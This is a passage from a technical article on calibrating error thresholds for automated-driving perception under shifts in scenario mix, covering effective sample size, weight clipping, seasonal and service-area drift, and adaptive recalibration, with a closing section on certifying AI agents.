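The reported distances grow with the prior weight as the formula predicts. The paper also uses the same symbol for the observed counts and the catalogue's counts, and attributes the growth to a stronger prior pulling the estimate away from the catalogue. This suggests that the paper compared the catalogue with a slightly altered copy of itself.

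The formula doesn't fully explain the reported values. They are about 3.5 times too large for the stated prior, and a prior with equal shares for all 32 classes, which is at a distance of 0.21 from the catalogue, doesn't reproduce them either. The paper also reports 0.0031 for a prior weight of 15, slightly below the 0.0034 that would fit the other values.

If someone drew 1,600 field cases at random from a mix identical to the catalogue's, the observed shares would still differ from the catalogue's by chance, by a distance of about 0.05 on average. That is more than ten times the largest reported value. Independent field data would therefore be very unlikely to agree with the catalogue to within 0.005.

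The difference matters to anyone who uses the distance to bound the loss of statistical coverage. With a distance of 0.005, a catalogue calibrated for a 10 per cent miss rate has a miss rate of at most 10.5 per cent in use. With 0.106, the limit is 20.6 per cent. The true rate might well be below 10 per cent, since the catalogue has too many difficult cases, but the distance alone can't show that.

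The Warwick team presents the example as a simplified illustration, and the method would work with independent counts. If 1,600 field cases had matched the prior exactly, the method would have given 0.106 for every prior weight. The catalogue and the estimate of use often come from the same limited data, a problem the team also plans to address.

### Frequency data that would settle the question

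Measuring exposure rates first requires a record of driving that was not used to build the catalogue. The recording must be continuous, not triggered only by striking events. Adding event-triggered recordings to continuous ones doesn't help by itself. De Gelder and colleagues warn that simply merging sources with different distributions gives inaccurate densities.

The amount of driving needed depends on the rarest class that matters. Estimating a rate to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100 occurrences. At 30 scenarios an hour, a class that makes up one case in 100,000 would take about 330,000 hours to occur 100 times. That is too much for a test programme with one car, but 1,000 cars driven for two hours a day would need only five and a half months. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), also from TNO, proposes determining exposure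 from data continuously uploaded by vehicles that drive many kilometres.

Each recorded case needs a label for every factor, so that the maker can count rainy nights on urban roads directly instead of multiplying the separate shares for rain, night and urban roads. Someone should also check a random sample of the recordings by hand to estimate how many scenarios the software misses.

The error bars on exposure rates should reflect how driving varies between days and vehicles. Resampling single scenarios would make the rates look more certain than they are, because scenarios from the same drive are not independent. Resampling whole days or vehicles avoids this. Scenario classes with no observed cases need an upper limit on their rate instead of a rate of zero.

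A maker can then test whether the rates are fine enough. It splits the field data into two halves, with different vehicles and different weeks in each, and calculates a weighted threshold from each half. If the thresholds are 6.2 and 6.3 metres, more precise rates would hardly change the result. If they are 4 and 8 metres, the maker needs more field data or fewer classes. For a camera that misjudges distances in a few per cent of cases, data from a modest fleet could probably pass this test. Passing it wouldn't make the rates valid for a different system. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that exposure depends on the system that drives, and TNO measured its rates with human drivers.

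## How much evidence is left after weighting

Weighting by correct exposure rates corrects the proportions of situations in the catalogue, but it can't add cases that the catalogue lacks. A catalogue of 1,000 cases may have only a few dozen from the situations that make up most driving. After weighting, those few dozen largely determine the threshold.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

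For scenario classes the formula becomes simple. With group weighting, each case in class k has a mass of qₖ/nₖ, its class's share in use divided by the class's number of calibration cases, and the masses add up to 1. The nₖ cases of the class then add nₖ × (qₖ/nₖ)² = qₖ²/nₖ to the sum of squares, so

effective sample size = 1 ÷ (q₁²/n₁ + q₂²/n₂ + …).

For a fixed total, this is largest when the catalogue has the same proportions as use, and it then equals the number of cases.

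Suppose a maker spreads 1,000 cases evenly over 32 classes, about 31 in each. One class, say clear daytime driving on a motorway, makes up 60 per cent of use, and the other 31 share the rest equally. The common class adds 0.6²/31.25 = 0.01152 to the sum of the squared case weights, and the others together add 0.00017. The effective sample size is 1/0.01169, or about 86.

Nearly all the loss comes from the common class. Even with a million cases in each of the other classes, the effective sample size could not exceed 31.25/0.36, or about 87. Doubling the whole catalogue would raise it to 171, but adding 100 cases to the common class would raise it to 344.

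In a catalogue rich in rare cases, the ordinary situations get the large weights, not the rare ones. Here a case of clear motorway driving has a weight of 0.6 ÷ (1/32) = 19.2, while every other case has a weight of about 0.4. Adding more cases of ordinary driving reduces the large weights without changing scenario coverage. These cases are easy to collect because a test vehicle records ordinary driving every day. Someone still has to find the true answers, but nobody has to stage the scenarios or wait for them.

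### One calibration set out of many

A small effective sample size lowers the average guarantee surprisingly little. For the even catalogue and a tolerable miss rate of 10 per cent, Bhattacharyya and Barber's theorem guarantees 88.1 per cent statistical coverage, which is 90 per cent minus the largest q/n of 1.9 percentage points. But that figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with the one set an assessor has may be lower.

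With 1,000 cases in the right proportions, the true miss rate varies around 10 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. An effective sample size of 86 raises the standard deviation to about 3.2 points, so roughly one maker in six would have a true miss rate above 13 per cent.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, works out this variation for large calibration sets drawn at random. It approaches a bell curve, and its width depends on the chi-squared divergence between the two mixes, a measure of their difference that equals the sum of q²/p, minus 1. Here p is a class's share in the calibration data, as before. Dividing the number of cases by one plus this divergence gives the effective sample size again. In terms of scenario classes, with m for a class's miss rate and a for the tolerable miss rate,

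variance of the true miss rate ≈ a² × (sum of qₖ²/nₖ) + (1 − 2a) × (sum of mₖqₖ²/nₖ).

If every class has the same miss rate, this reduces to a(1 − a) divided by the effective sample size. Otherwise the effective sample size can mislead, as it does in the two-class example. Take 200 cases from the catalogue of half dry days and half wet nights, and reweight them to each region:

| | Effective sample size | Standard deviation it suggests | Standard deviation from the full formula |
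|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy city | 147 | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Dry region | 122 | 2.7 points | 2.3 points |

The city has the larger effective sample size but the less reliable threshold. Almost all its misses happen on wet nights, which are heavily weighted there, so each miss in the calibration data moves the result a lot. In the dry region, about 40 per cent of the misses in use come from the lightly weighted wet nights. In a starker example from Pournaderi, three changes of mix with the same effective sample size have variances that differ by more than a factor of two.

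The paper also covers estimated weights, provided a fixed number of parameters describes them, as class shares do. In its worked example, estimating the weights from separate data always adds variation. But the variation can be smaller than with the exact weights if the estimate also uses the conditions of the calibration cases and the field sample is larger than the calibration set. Bhattacharyya and Barber found a similar benefit in using the calibration set's own class counts.

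Makers who estimate the variation by resampling have to redraw both the field data and the calibration cases, and recalculate the weights each time. Holding the weights fixed can make the estimate too optimistic when the weights came from separate data.

### A bound for the set in hand

A large-sample approximation is of limited use to an assessor with 1,000 cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a bound with explicit constants that holds for any number of cases. The maker adds a margin g and computes the weighted threshold for a statistical coverage of 1 − a + g instead of 1 − a. The true miss rate of that particular threshold is then at most a, at a confidence level chosen in advance.

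The proof is short:

1. Suppose the threshold is too low, so that the true miss rate exceeds a. The threshold then lies below a certain fixed score, the one that a share a of the cases in use exceed.
2. The procedure stops at a threshold only when the weighted share of scores up to that point reaches 1 − a + g. So at least that much of the weight lies below the fixed score, although on average at most 1 − a would.
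3. The calibration set therefore has an excess of at least g at a single fixed score, and a standard inequality limits the probability of such an excess.

For a confidence of 1 − d and n cases, the main part of the margin is

g ≈ √(2 × ln(1/d) × V ÷ n),

where V = a² × (1 + chi-squared divergence) + (1 − 2a) × L. To find L, rank the cases in use by weight, take the top share a, and multiply their average weight by a. This allows for the worst possibility, that all the misses fall where the weights are largest. The full formula adds smaller terms, some of which depend on the largest weight.

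The bound was designed for large weights that affect few cases. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05 per cent of the calibration distribution and 1 per cent of use, so its weight is about 21. For a tolerable miss rate of 5 per cent, V is 0.24, a quarter of the value the largest weight alone would give. In the 32-class catalogue, the large weight applies to 60 per cent of use. V is 1.65, compared with 1.73 for the largest weight alone, so the refinement hardly helps.

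Pournaderi assumes that the calibration cases are random draws and that the weights are known and bounded. Engineers usually plan how many cases each class gets. The same three steps work for planned counts if the cases are independent and those in each class match use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities with limited ranges, then gives a simple margin:

g = √(ln(1/d) ÷ (2 × effective sample size)).

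At 95 per cent confidence, the effective sample size must exceed 150 for this margin to be smaller than a tolerable miss rate of 10 per cent. The table shows the results of both formulas for the 32-class example.

| Catalogue | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Margin, random draws | Margin, planned counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, spread evenly | 19.2 | 86 | 11.4 points | 13.2 points |
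| 2,000 cases, spread evenly | 19.2 | 171 | 7.7 points | 9.4 points |
| 1,000 spread evenly, plus 100 ordinary | 5.0 | 344 | 5.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,000 spread evenly, plus 300 ordinary | 2.4 | 799 | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 in the proportions of use | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |

In the first row, the margins exceed 10 points, so the required level is above 100 per cent and the prediction set contains every possible answer. A sharper inequality in the same paper usually reduces the margin by 9 to 12 per cent, which would only make this catalogue a borderline case for a finite threshold.

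The maker could instead use the largest of the 1,000 scores as the threshold. The miss rate in use would then be at most the largest q/n multiplied by ln(1/d), which is 5.8 per cent here, by the reasoning behind Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for failure-free tests. That result is valid, but the largest score in a catalogue full of hard cases probably comes from one of the hardest, so every prediction set would be wide enough to cover that case.

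Another option, from Park and colleagues, is to keep each case with a probability proportional to its weight and treat the kept cases as an ordinary sample from use. This would keep about 52 of the 1,000 cases. Pournaderi finds that this sometimes gives narrower prediction sets, especially with small calibration sets, but the result depends on which cases happen to be kept. In one test, 300 repetitions on the same 5,000 cases gave statistical coverage ranging from about 93 to 99 per cent, against a target of 95. Two assessors with the same data could therefore approve different thresholds.

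No method that sets a single threshold can avoid the loss of evidence entirely. Pournaderi proves that, unless the calibration set is very small, every such method has some distribution of scores for which the true miss rate is off target by at least

0.18 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ effective sample size)

with a probability of at least one quarter. For the even catalogue this is only 0.6 points, far less than the margins in the table. There may be room for better methods, but they too would need a larger effective sample size to become much more precise.

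The extra confidence makes the prediction sets wider. Pournaderi changed the mix in four public data sets and aimed for a miss rate of 10 per cent. The largest weights ranged from 7 to 58. Without a margin, the true miss rate exceeded the target for about half of the calibration sets. With the sharper margin, it did so for at most 0.1 per cent of them, but the prediction sets were 9 to 78 per cent wider. In the example with the 1 per cent subgroup, the extra width fell from 19 per cent with 2,000 cases to 5 per cent with 20,000.

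### Clipping the largest weights

The opposite problem arises when the calibration data contain almost nothing from a situation that matters in use. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) gives an example in which a single case ruins the calibration. Suppose a kind of situation makes up 10 per cent of use but only one in a million calibration draws, which gives each such case a weight of about 100,000. A calibration set of 10,000 cases has a 1 per cent chance of including one. If it does, that case carries about 92 per cent of the total weight, and the threshold for 90 per cent statistical coverage can drop to that case's score. If that score is low, the system misses about 90 per cent of the cases in use.

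Group weighting with the actual class counts limits how much evidence is lost, because it never gives a case more than its class's share, here 10 per cent. But weights that depend on continuous quantities, such as the exact gap and speed in a cut-in, have no class counts to limit them and can be unbounded. If the chi-squared divergence is infinite, the errors shrink more slowly than usual as data accumulate. For one family of such weights, according to Pournaderi's later paper, halving the error can take eight times as many cases instead of the usual four.

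Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. This makes the threshold more stable but removes part of the deployment mix from the calculation. For scenario classes and a limit B, the part removed is

clipped share = sum of (qₖ − B × pₖ) over the classes where this is positive.

Wang and Goel correct for the loss by raising the target level by the clipped share plus an allowance for estimation error. With class shares, the clipped weights are easy to learn. If the samples are the same size, each weight is the class's field count divided by its calibration count, capped at B.

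Clipping works well for Pournaderi's 1 per cent subgroup. Clipping its weight from 21 to 5 removes only 0.8 per cent of use, so the target level rises from 95 to 95.8 per cent before adding any other margin. With 2,000 cases, clipping at 5 reduced the extra width of the prediction sets from 19 to 14 per cent.

Clipping does not help the even 32-class catalogue, where the large weight belongs to ordinary driving. Clipping that weight from 19.2 to 5 would remove 44 per cent of use and raise the target level to 134 per cent, which is impossible. The limit has to stay above 16 to keep the clipped share below 10 per cent. At a limit of 18, the target level rises to 93.8 per cent, while the effective sample size rises only from 86 to 90. Adding a hundred cases of ordinary driving would increase the effective sample size far more.

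The correction raises the threshold for everyone, including people whose driving has nothing to do with the clipped cases, because the method can't determine where the additional misses would fall. Wang and Goel leave limiting the correction to the inputs that need it for future work. Once the clipped share and the other margins together reach the tolerable miss rate, the prediction set contains every answer. A maker who claims a miss rate of 0.1 per cent must therefore clip away less than 0.1 per cent of use.

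Wang and Goel prove that the corrected threshold works for nearly every calibration set that is large enough. Their proof allows a tolerance for error and adds five times that tolerance to the target level. With a limit of 5, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the proof's constants require about 35 million labelled cases. Pournaderi's version for known weights requires only thousands.

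Their experiments used much less data. One used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 182 possible species and a target of 80 per cent statistical coverage. In each of 30 trials, the researchers drew 20 camera locations for calibration and 20 others for testing. Without weights, statistical coverage averaged well below the target. With ordinary or clipped weighting, it averaged close to 80 per cent, and it varied least from trial to trial with clipped weighting. But with limits of 40 and 80, statistical coverage fell significantly short.

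A second experiment, which predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, shows that the correction makes up for clipped weights but not for weights that were wrong before clipping. The researchers calibrated on communities where a racial group's share of the population was at or below the median, and tested on the rest. For the splits by Hispanic and Asian population, results varied widely with ordinary weighting and less with clipping. For the split by Black population, statistical coverage was far too low unless the clipping limit was high or the weights were not clipped. Wang and Goel suggest that their model of the weights did not fit the difference between the two sets of communities in this split.

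### Figures for the safety case

A safety case that relies on reweighting should report the largest weight, the effective sample size and the margin for the actual calibration set. The first two need only the class counts and shares, so the maker can calculate them before paying for any true answers. If the largest weight belongs to a common class, the maker should collect more ordinary cases, but if it belongs to a class with a tiny share of use, clipping may be enough. *In-Context Graphical Inference* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) already reports an effective sample size, about 315 for one test on protein data, and lists the quality of the weights among the limits of its method.

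The count must include only independent cases. If the 31 motorway cases are successive images from three drives, a cautious approach is to count each drive as one case. The maker should also repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible exposure rates, because an error in the share of a common class changes both the threshold and the effective sample size.

For the catalogue with 300 additional ordinary cases, the report could state a largest weight of 2.4, an effective sample size of 799 and a margin of 4.3 points. The maker would compute the weighted threshold for 94.3 per cent statistical coverage and claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate in use is at most 10 per cent. An assessor could check every step from the class counts, the shares and the scores. The claim would still depend on the shares being correct and on the cases in each class matching those in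 the field.

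## Whether scenario classes and their rates stay the same in the field

A maker can measure every exposure rate correctly, keep plenty of evidence after weighting, and still get the wrong miss rate. Weighting changes how much each scenario class counts, but not the catalogue's cases within it. It also relies on rates measured earlier, which may have changed since.

### Cases inside a class

The cases in a catalogue are rarely sampled at random from real driving. Zhao and colleagues observe that testers normally choose the concrete scenarios within a logical scenario by a method they consider more efficient, such as an optimisation algorithm, and ignore how often each scenario occurs in operation. An optimiser that searches for near-collisions fills the class "wet night, urban road" with the most dangerous cases it can construct, while an engineer who picks one typical example per class makes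 the class easier than it is on the road.

In tests on *SafeBench* (2022), a simulation platform that generates safety-critical scenarios, driving algorithms did much worse on those scenarios than on benign ones. A catalogue could list both kinds under the same class label.

If testers know the distribution the optimiser draws from, they can correct for it by importance sampling within the class. They can't do this for cases an engineer picked by hand, because those cases have no known distribution.

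Other differences come from factors that nobody recorded, such as dirt on the camera, worn lane markings or how closely local drivers follow each other. Which factors matter depends on the system. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of the colour of the vehicle ahead, which belongs in the scenario description only if the system reacts to it. A catalogue detailed enough for one system may therefore omit a factor that matters for another.

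The two-class example shows the effect on the miss rate. The weighted threshold for the rainy city, with 20 per cent dry days and 80 per cent wet nights, was 6.25 metres. Suppose those shares are exactly right, but the average error on wet nights in the field differs from the catalogue's 3 metres.

| Wet nights in the field | Average error | Wet-night miss rate | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
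| The same as in the catalogue | 3 m | 12.5% | 10% |
| Harder, because road dirt collects on the lens | 4 m | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| Easier, because an optimiser chose the catalogue's cases | 2 m | 4.4% | 3.6% |

With dirty lenses, the correctly weighted threshold gives a higher miss rate than the 15.6 per cent that the unweighted catalogue gave in this city when the classes matched. If m is a class's miss rate in the catalogue and m′ its miss rate in the field, both at the same threshold, the error that remains with correct shares is

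q₁(m′₁ − m₁) + q₂(m′₂ − m₂) + …

Better exposure data cannot reduce this sum. The maker needs field cases with known correct answers, at least in the classes that account for most use. Pournaderi mentions a two-sample test for the assumption that only the mix has changed. A simpler check is to count misses within one class. With about 110 independent wet-night cases from the field, a test at the 5 per cent level would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a miss rate of 21 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent.

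### Measured differences

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports a measured difference within a single kind of scenario, the cut-in. It uses 25,906 recordings from the cars of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, to compare 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of other vehicles nearby.

| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
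|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps below 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps below 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Speed could explain part of the difference, but the medians still differed, at 7.51 and 9.25 metres, when the researchers compared only cut-ins ahead of vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

Suppose a system misses 20 per cent of cut-ins with a gap below 10 metres and 5 per cent of the others. Its overall miss rate for cut-ins is 12.8 per cent with the gaps that human-driven vehicles meet and 15.2 per cent with the gaps that the Waymo car met. The rates differ even if the exposure rate for cut-ins is perfectly accurate. A system that fails mainly at gaps below 5 metres would do better in the field than the human-driven data suggest, so the Waymo car's shorter median gap doesn't determine whether those data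 overstate or understate the miss rate.

A shorter gap also does not necessarily mean more danger. In 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the Waymo car was no faster than the vehicle cutting in, so the gap was not closing at that moment. The exact size of the difference is also uncertain, because the paper's median for the smallest distance during the lane change, 12.1 metres, is larger than its median gap at entry, even though the entry is part of the lane change.

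The study measured gaps and speeds but not how often a system failed. Evidence on failures is generally scarcer. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research comparing simulated with real tests, counts 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception and only 34 that compare safety outcomes. A maker can therefore find much more guidance on whether a simulated camera image looks right than on whether a simulated class has the right failure rate.

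### Rates that move with the season and the service area

Exposure rates may change after someone has measured them. Zhao and colleagues list changes in the operational profile over time, for example from new roads and roadworks, among the open questions for testing automated vehicles.

A bound that is correct for the year can fail in one season. Suppose wet nights make up 10 per cent of cases in summer and 50 per cent in winter, and the two seasons contribute equal numbers of cases. A maker who weights the two-class catalogue to the annual average of 30 per cent gets a threshold of 3.80 metres. The miss rate over the year is the promised 10 per cent, but it is 4.8 per cent in summer and 15.2 per cent in winter.

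Waymo's researchers have measured how much a change of place and time matters for human drivers. To judge its cars, the company compares their crash rate with a human one, but people don't drive in the same places or at the same hours as a taxi fleet. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, therefore adjusted the human rate to Waymo's driving. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculated the human crash rate in each from police and traffic records. The adjusted rate is

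sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell).

This is the same correction as weighting a catalogue, with cells in place of scenario classes. In San Francisco, it raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The table gives the factors for 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024.

| County | Police-reported crashes | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with serious or fatal injury |
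|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.47 |
| Maricopa (Phoenix) | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 | 1.34 | 0.99 |

The factor also changed over time. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset neighbourhood, where human crash rates are lower than in other parts of the city, and the factor was below 1. It rose above 1 as the service spread to the busier north-east, and later stabilised. In Arizona, it was 1.01 for an older fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the newer fleet, which also serves downtown Phoenix. Weights from the first months in either place would have been badly out of date a year later.

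Crash rates also vary with the time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo drove 40.5 per cent of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 per cent for human drivers. Adjusting for the hour alone raised the human crash rate by 7 per cent for police-reported crashes and by 16 per cent for crashes in which an airbag deployed.

Chen and colleagues lacked the traffic data to adjust for place and hour together. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues did so in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using more detailed traffic counts for four counties and 127 million driverless miles. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human crash rate, depending on the severity of the crash. Hours when most people rarely drive contribute substantially to this difference. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), overnight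 driving makes up 1.5 per cent of human mileage and four times that share of the company's fleet mileage.

Everyone who wrote the 2024 study works for Waymo, and the adjustment usually raises the human rate that the company wants to beat. But the human figures come from public records, so others can check them. A more important limit for calibration is that the factors describe how hard a mix of streets and hours is for people. They apply to a learned system only if the same streets and hours are hard for its software.

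Chen and colleagues also warn of "unmeasured confounders within slices", which is the same within-class problem. Two drivers can cover the same square kilometre on different streets, and the study's traffic data often lack local roads.

### A mix that changed by decision

Gradual change gives a maker time to notice. A regulator or the maker itself can also change the deployment mix within a day.

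Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It paused them in May 2026 because of how its cars handled construction zones (SFist, 2026). It also recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into closed freeway lanes at speed. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo's internal review began with one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. The five events in one day probably had a common cause, such as a particular closure, so an average monthly rate would have been a poor guide to that day.

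On 11 November 2026, after further incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that the order covered only California, but that Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

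An invented example shows how such a halt affects an error bound. Freeways make up 30 per cent of a fleet's cases, with a miss rate of 2 per cent, and city streets make up the other 70 per cent, with a miss rate of 13.4 per cent. The overall miss rate is 10 per cent. When the fleet stops using freeways, the overall miss rate rises to 13.4 per cent, although the software, the streets and the calibration data have not changed. Scenario coverage is still full, because the catalogue still includes every class that the fleet meets.

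Because the maker knows about the decision, it can easily make part of the correction by setting the freeway share to zero and recalculating the threshold before the next ride. The rest requires new measurements, because passengers who still want to cross the city now travel on large surface roads, which changes the mix among the street classes too. Those roads may also be riskier. For human drivers in the 50 largest American urban areas, Waymo estimates that the rate of fatal crashes on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways.

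A change in the permitted area affects exposure rates more slowly. In November 2025, California greatly enlarged the area in which Waymo may operate, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that the company had announced no timetable for using the new parts. The permit immediately extended where the cars could drive, but exposure rates in the new parts stayed at zero until the company sent cars there.

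### Changes that the system causes

An automated vehicle's own driving also affects which situations it meets, partly because the people around it respond to it.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two reasons why drivers cut in more closely ahead of a Waymo car. Some may exploit a car they expect to give way, and others may feel safe because the car brakes smoothly and reliably. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues found that people in a driving simulator drove differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them (*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, 2026).

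A car's appearance can also affect how other drivers react to it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers following another car reacted differently to an automated car only if they could recognise it as automated. A maker who collects calibration cases with unmarked cars may therefore record driver behaviour that the finished product will not encounter. The field experiments were small, and one had only 18 participants, so the size of such effects in ordinary traffic is uncertain.

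Correcting the threshold can change the mix of scenarios again. If the maker widens the prediction sets, the car may leave more room ahead, which invites more cut-ins, and the weights then understate the share of cut-ins. The maker would have to measure the mix again each time the system's behaviour changes, and repeat the calculation until neither the threshold nor the mix changes much.

### Recalibrating on recent data

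The most direct remedy is to discard old cases and run ordinary conformal calibration on recent ones from the field. This handles changes both in the class shares and within the classes. It guarantees the average miss rate if the recent cases and the next one come from the same distribution. It requires a true answer for every case in the calibration set.

A short window of recent data contains up-to-date cases, but few of them. Suppose the maker labels 100 random field cases a week, and the distribution of cases moves by at most 0.01 a week in total variation distance, which bounds the loss of statistical coverage. With a tolerable miss rate of 10 per cent, the trade-off is as follows.

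| Window | Labelled cases | Largest possible loss from drift | Standard deviation of the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 100 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 8 weeks | 800 | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 52 weeks | 5,200 | 26.5 points | 0.4 points |

The drift column is a worst case in which the mix moves steadily in one direction, and the actual loss would usually be much smaller. A window of a few weeks is probably sensible here. But for a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is finite only with at least 999 cases, or ten weeks of labels. The drift over ten weeks could be many times the tolerable miss rate.

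No window of recent cases helps immediately after a sudden change, because every case in it comes from the old mix. The day after freeway driving stops, for example, the maker would do better to remove the freeway cases than to wait for new ones.

### Monitoring class shares

Counting scenario classes in service takes much less work, because it requires only the class of each case and not the true answer. A vehicle already records its position and the time, and weather records can supply much of the other information needed to classify a case.

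With updated shares for each class, the maker can recalculate the weights and keep the old labelled catalogue. This restores the guarantee on the average miss rate, provided the cases inside each class still match those in the catalogue. If the camera lenses get dirtier while the weather stays the same, the cases will differ but the class counts will not change, so the monitoring will raise no alarm.

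Detecting a change in a rare class takes time. If a class grows from 1 to 2 per cent of cases, a test at the 5 per cent level needs about 800 independent cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A maker who runs such a test every week also has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when the rate stays the same. Testing at the 0.1 per cent level reduces this chance to about 5 per cent, but real changes then take longer to detect.

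### Thresholds that follow the errors

A third approach makes no assumption about the mix. Methods of this kind, often called adaptive conformal inference, move the threshold after each case according to whether it was a miss. In a simple version with a tolerable miss rate a and a step size g:

1. After a miss, raise the threshold by g × (1 − a).
2. After any other case, lower it by g × a.

With a target miss rate of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.5 metres, each miss raises the threshold by 0.45 metres and each case without a miss lowers it by 0.05 metres. The threshold stays level over time only if there is one miss for every nine cases without one.

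The guarantee follows from adding up the moves. After T cases,

last threshold − first threshold = g × (number of misses − a × T).

Dividing by g × T gives

observed miss rate − a = (last threshold − first threshold) ÷ (g × T).

If all scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold cannot drift far outside that range, because it falls when it is above B, where there are no misses, and rises when it is below 0, where every case is a miss. If it starts within the range, the first and last thresholds therefore differ by at most B + g. For example, if no distance error exceeds 20 metres and g is 0.5 metres, the observed miss rate over 10,000 cases is within 20.5 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, of the target.

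This result uses no probability, so it holds through new seasons, freeway halts and changes inside a class, and even if an opponent chooses every input. But the maker needs the true answer soon after each case. A more accurate sensor might supply the true distance to a truck within a second, but for many other tasks a person has to supply the answer days later. If the maker labels only a random sample, T counts the labelled cases, and the result applies to the rest only as closely as that sample represents them.

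The method also raises its threshold only after a miss. Suppose the threshold has settled at 2.30 metres in a long dry spell and the car then drives into a wet night, for which the right threshold is 6.91 metres. If each miss raises the threshold by 0.45 metres, it takes at least 11 misses to reach the right value. That may be acceptable for a distance estimate that other sensors can check, but it does not protect against an error that could kill someone the first time it happens. The long-run average can also hide a class with a very high miss rate, just as the ordinary guarantee can.

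### Drift and chosen inputs in a certificate for AI agents

Software that answers questions or carries out tasks for users is subject to the same changes, and its users can choose what to ask. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes asking a system each question several times and ranking the answers by frequency. Conformal calibration then sets how far down the list a user has to go to find an acceptable answer.

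The proposal handles drift by recalibrating periodically. After an update to the agent, the certifier runs the new version on the same calibration set. Apart from the labels, this costs little. Asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each question in five benchmarks ten times costs at most about $84. For a new field of use, the proposal recommends a few hundred labelled questions from that field, because results on public benchmarks may not carry over.

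Running a new version of the agent on the same questions corrects for changes in the agent but not for changes in what people ask. To correct for those, the certifier needs new questions from actual use. A few hundred labels also leave a wide margin of error. By the proposal's formula, statistical coverage with 250 questions could be up to 8 percentage points below the target, at 95 per cent confidence.

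The proposal offers no guarantee against users who choose their questions after seeing the calibration set. Exchangeability then "fails by design", in the proposal's words, and its threat model excludes this case. Recalibrating on fresh questions would help only until those users saw the new set too. Adjusting the threshold as errors are observed would still keep the long-run miss rate near its target if someone checked enough of the answers, but the users could still choose which questions the system gets wrong.
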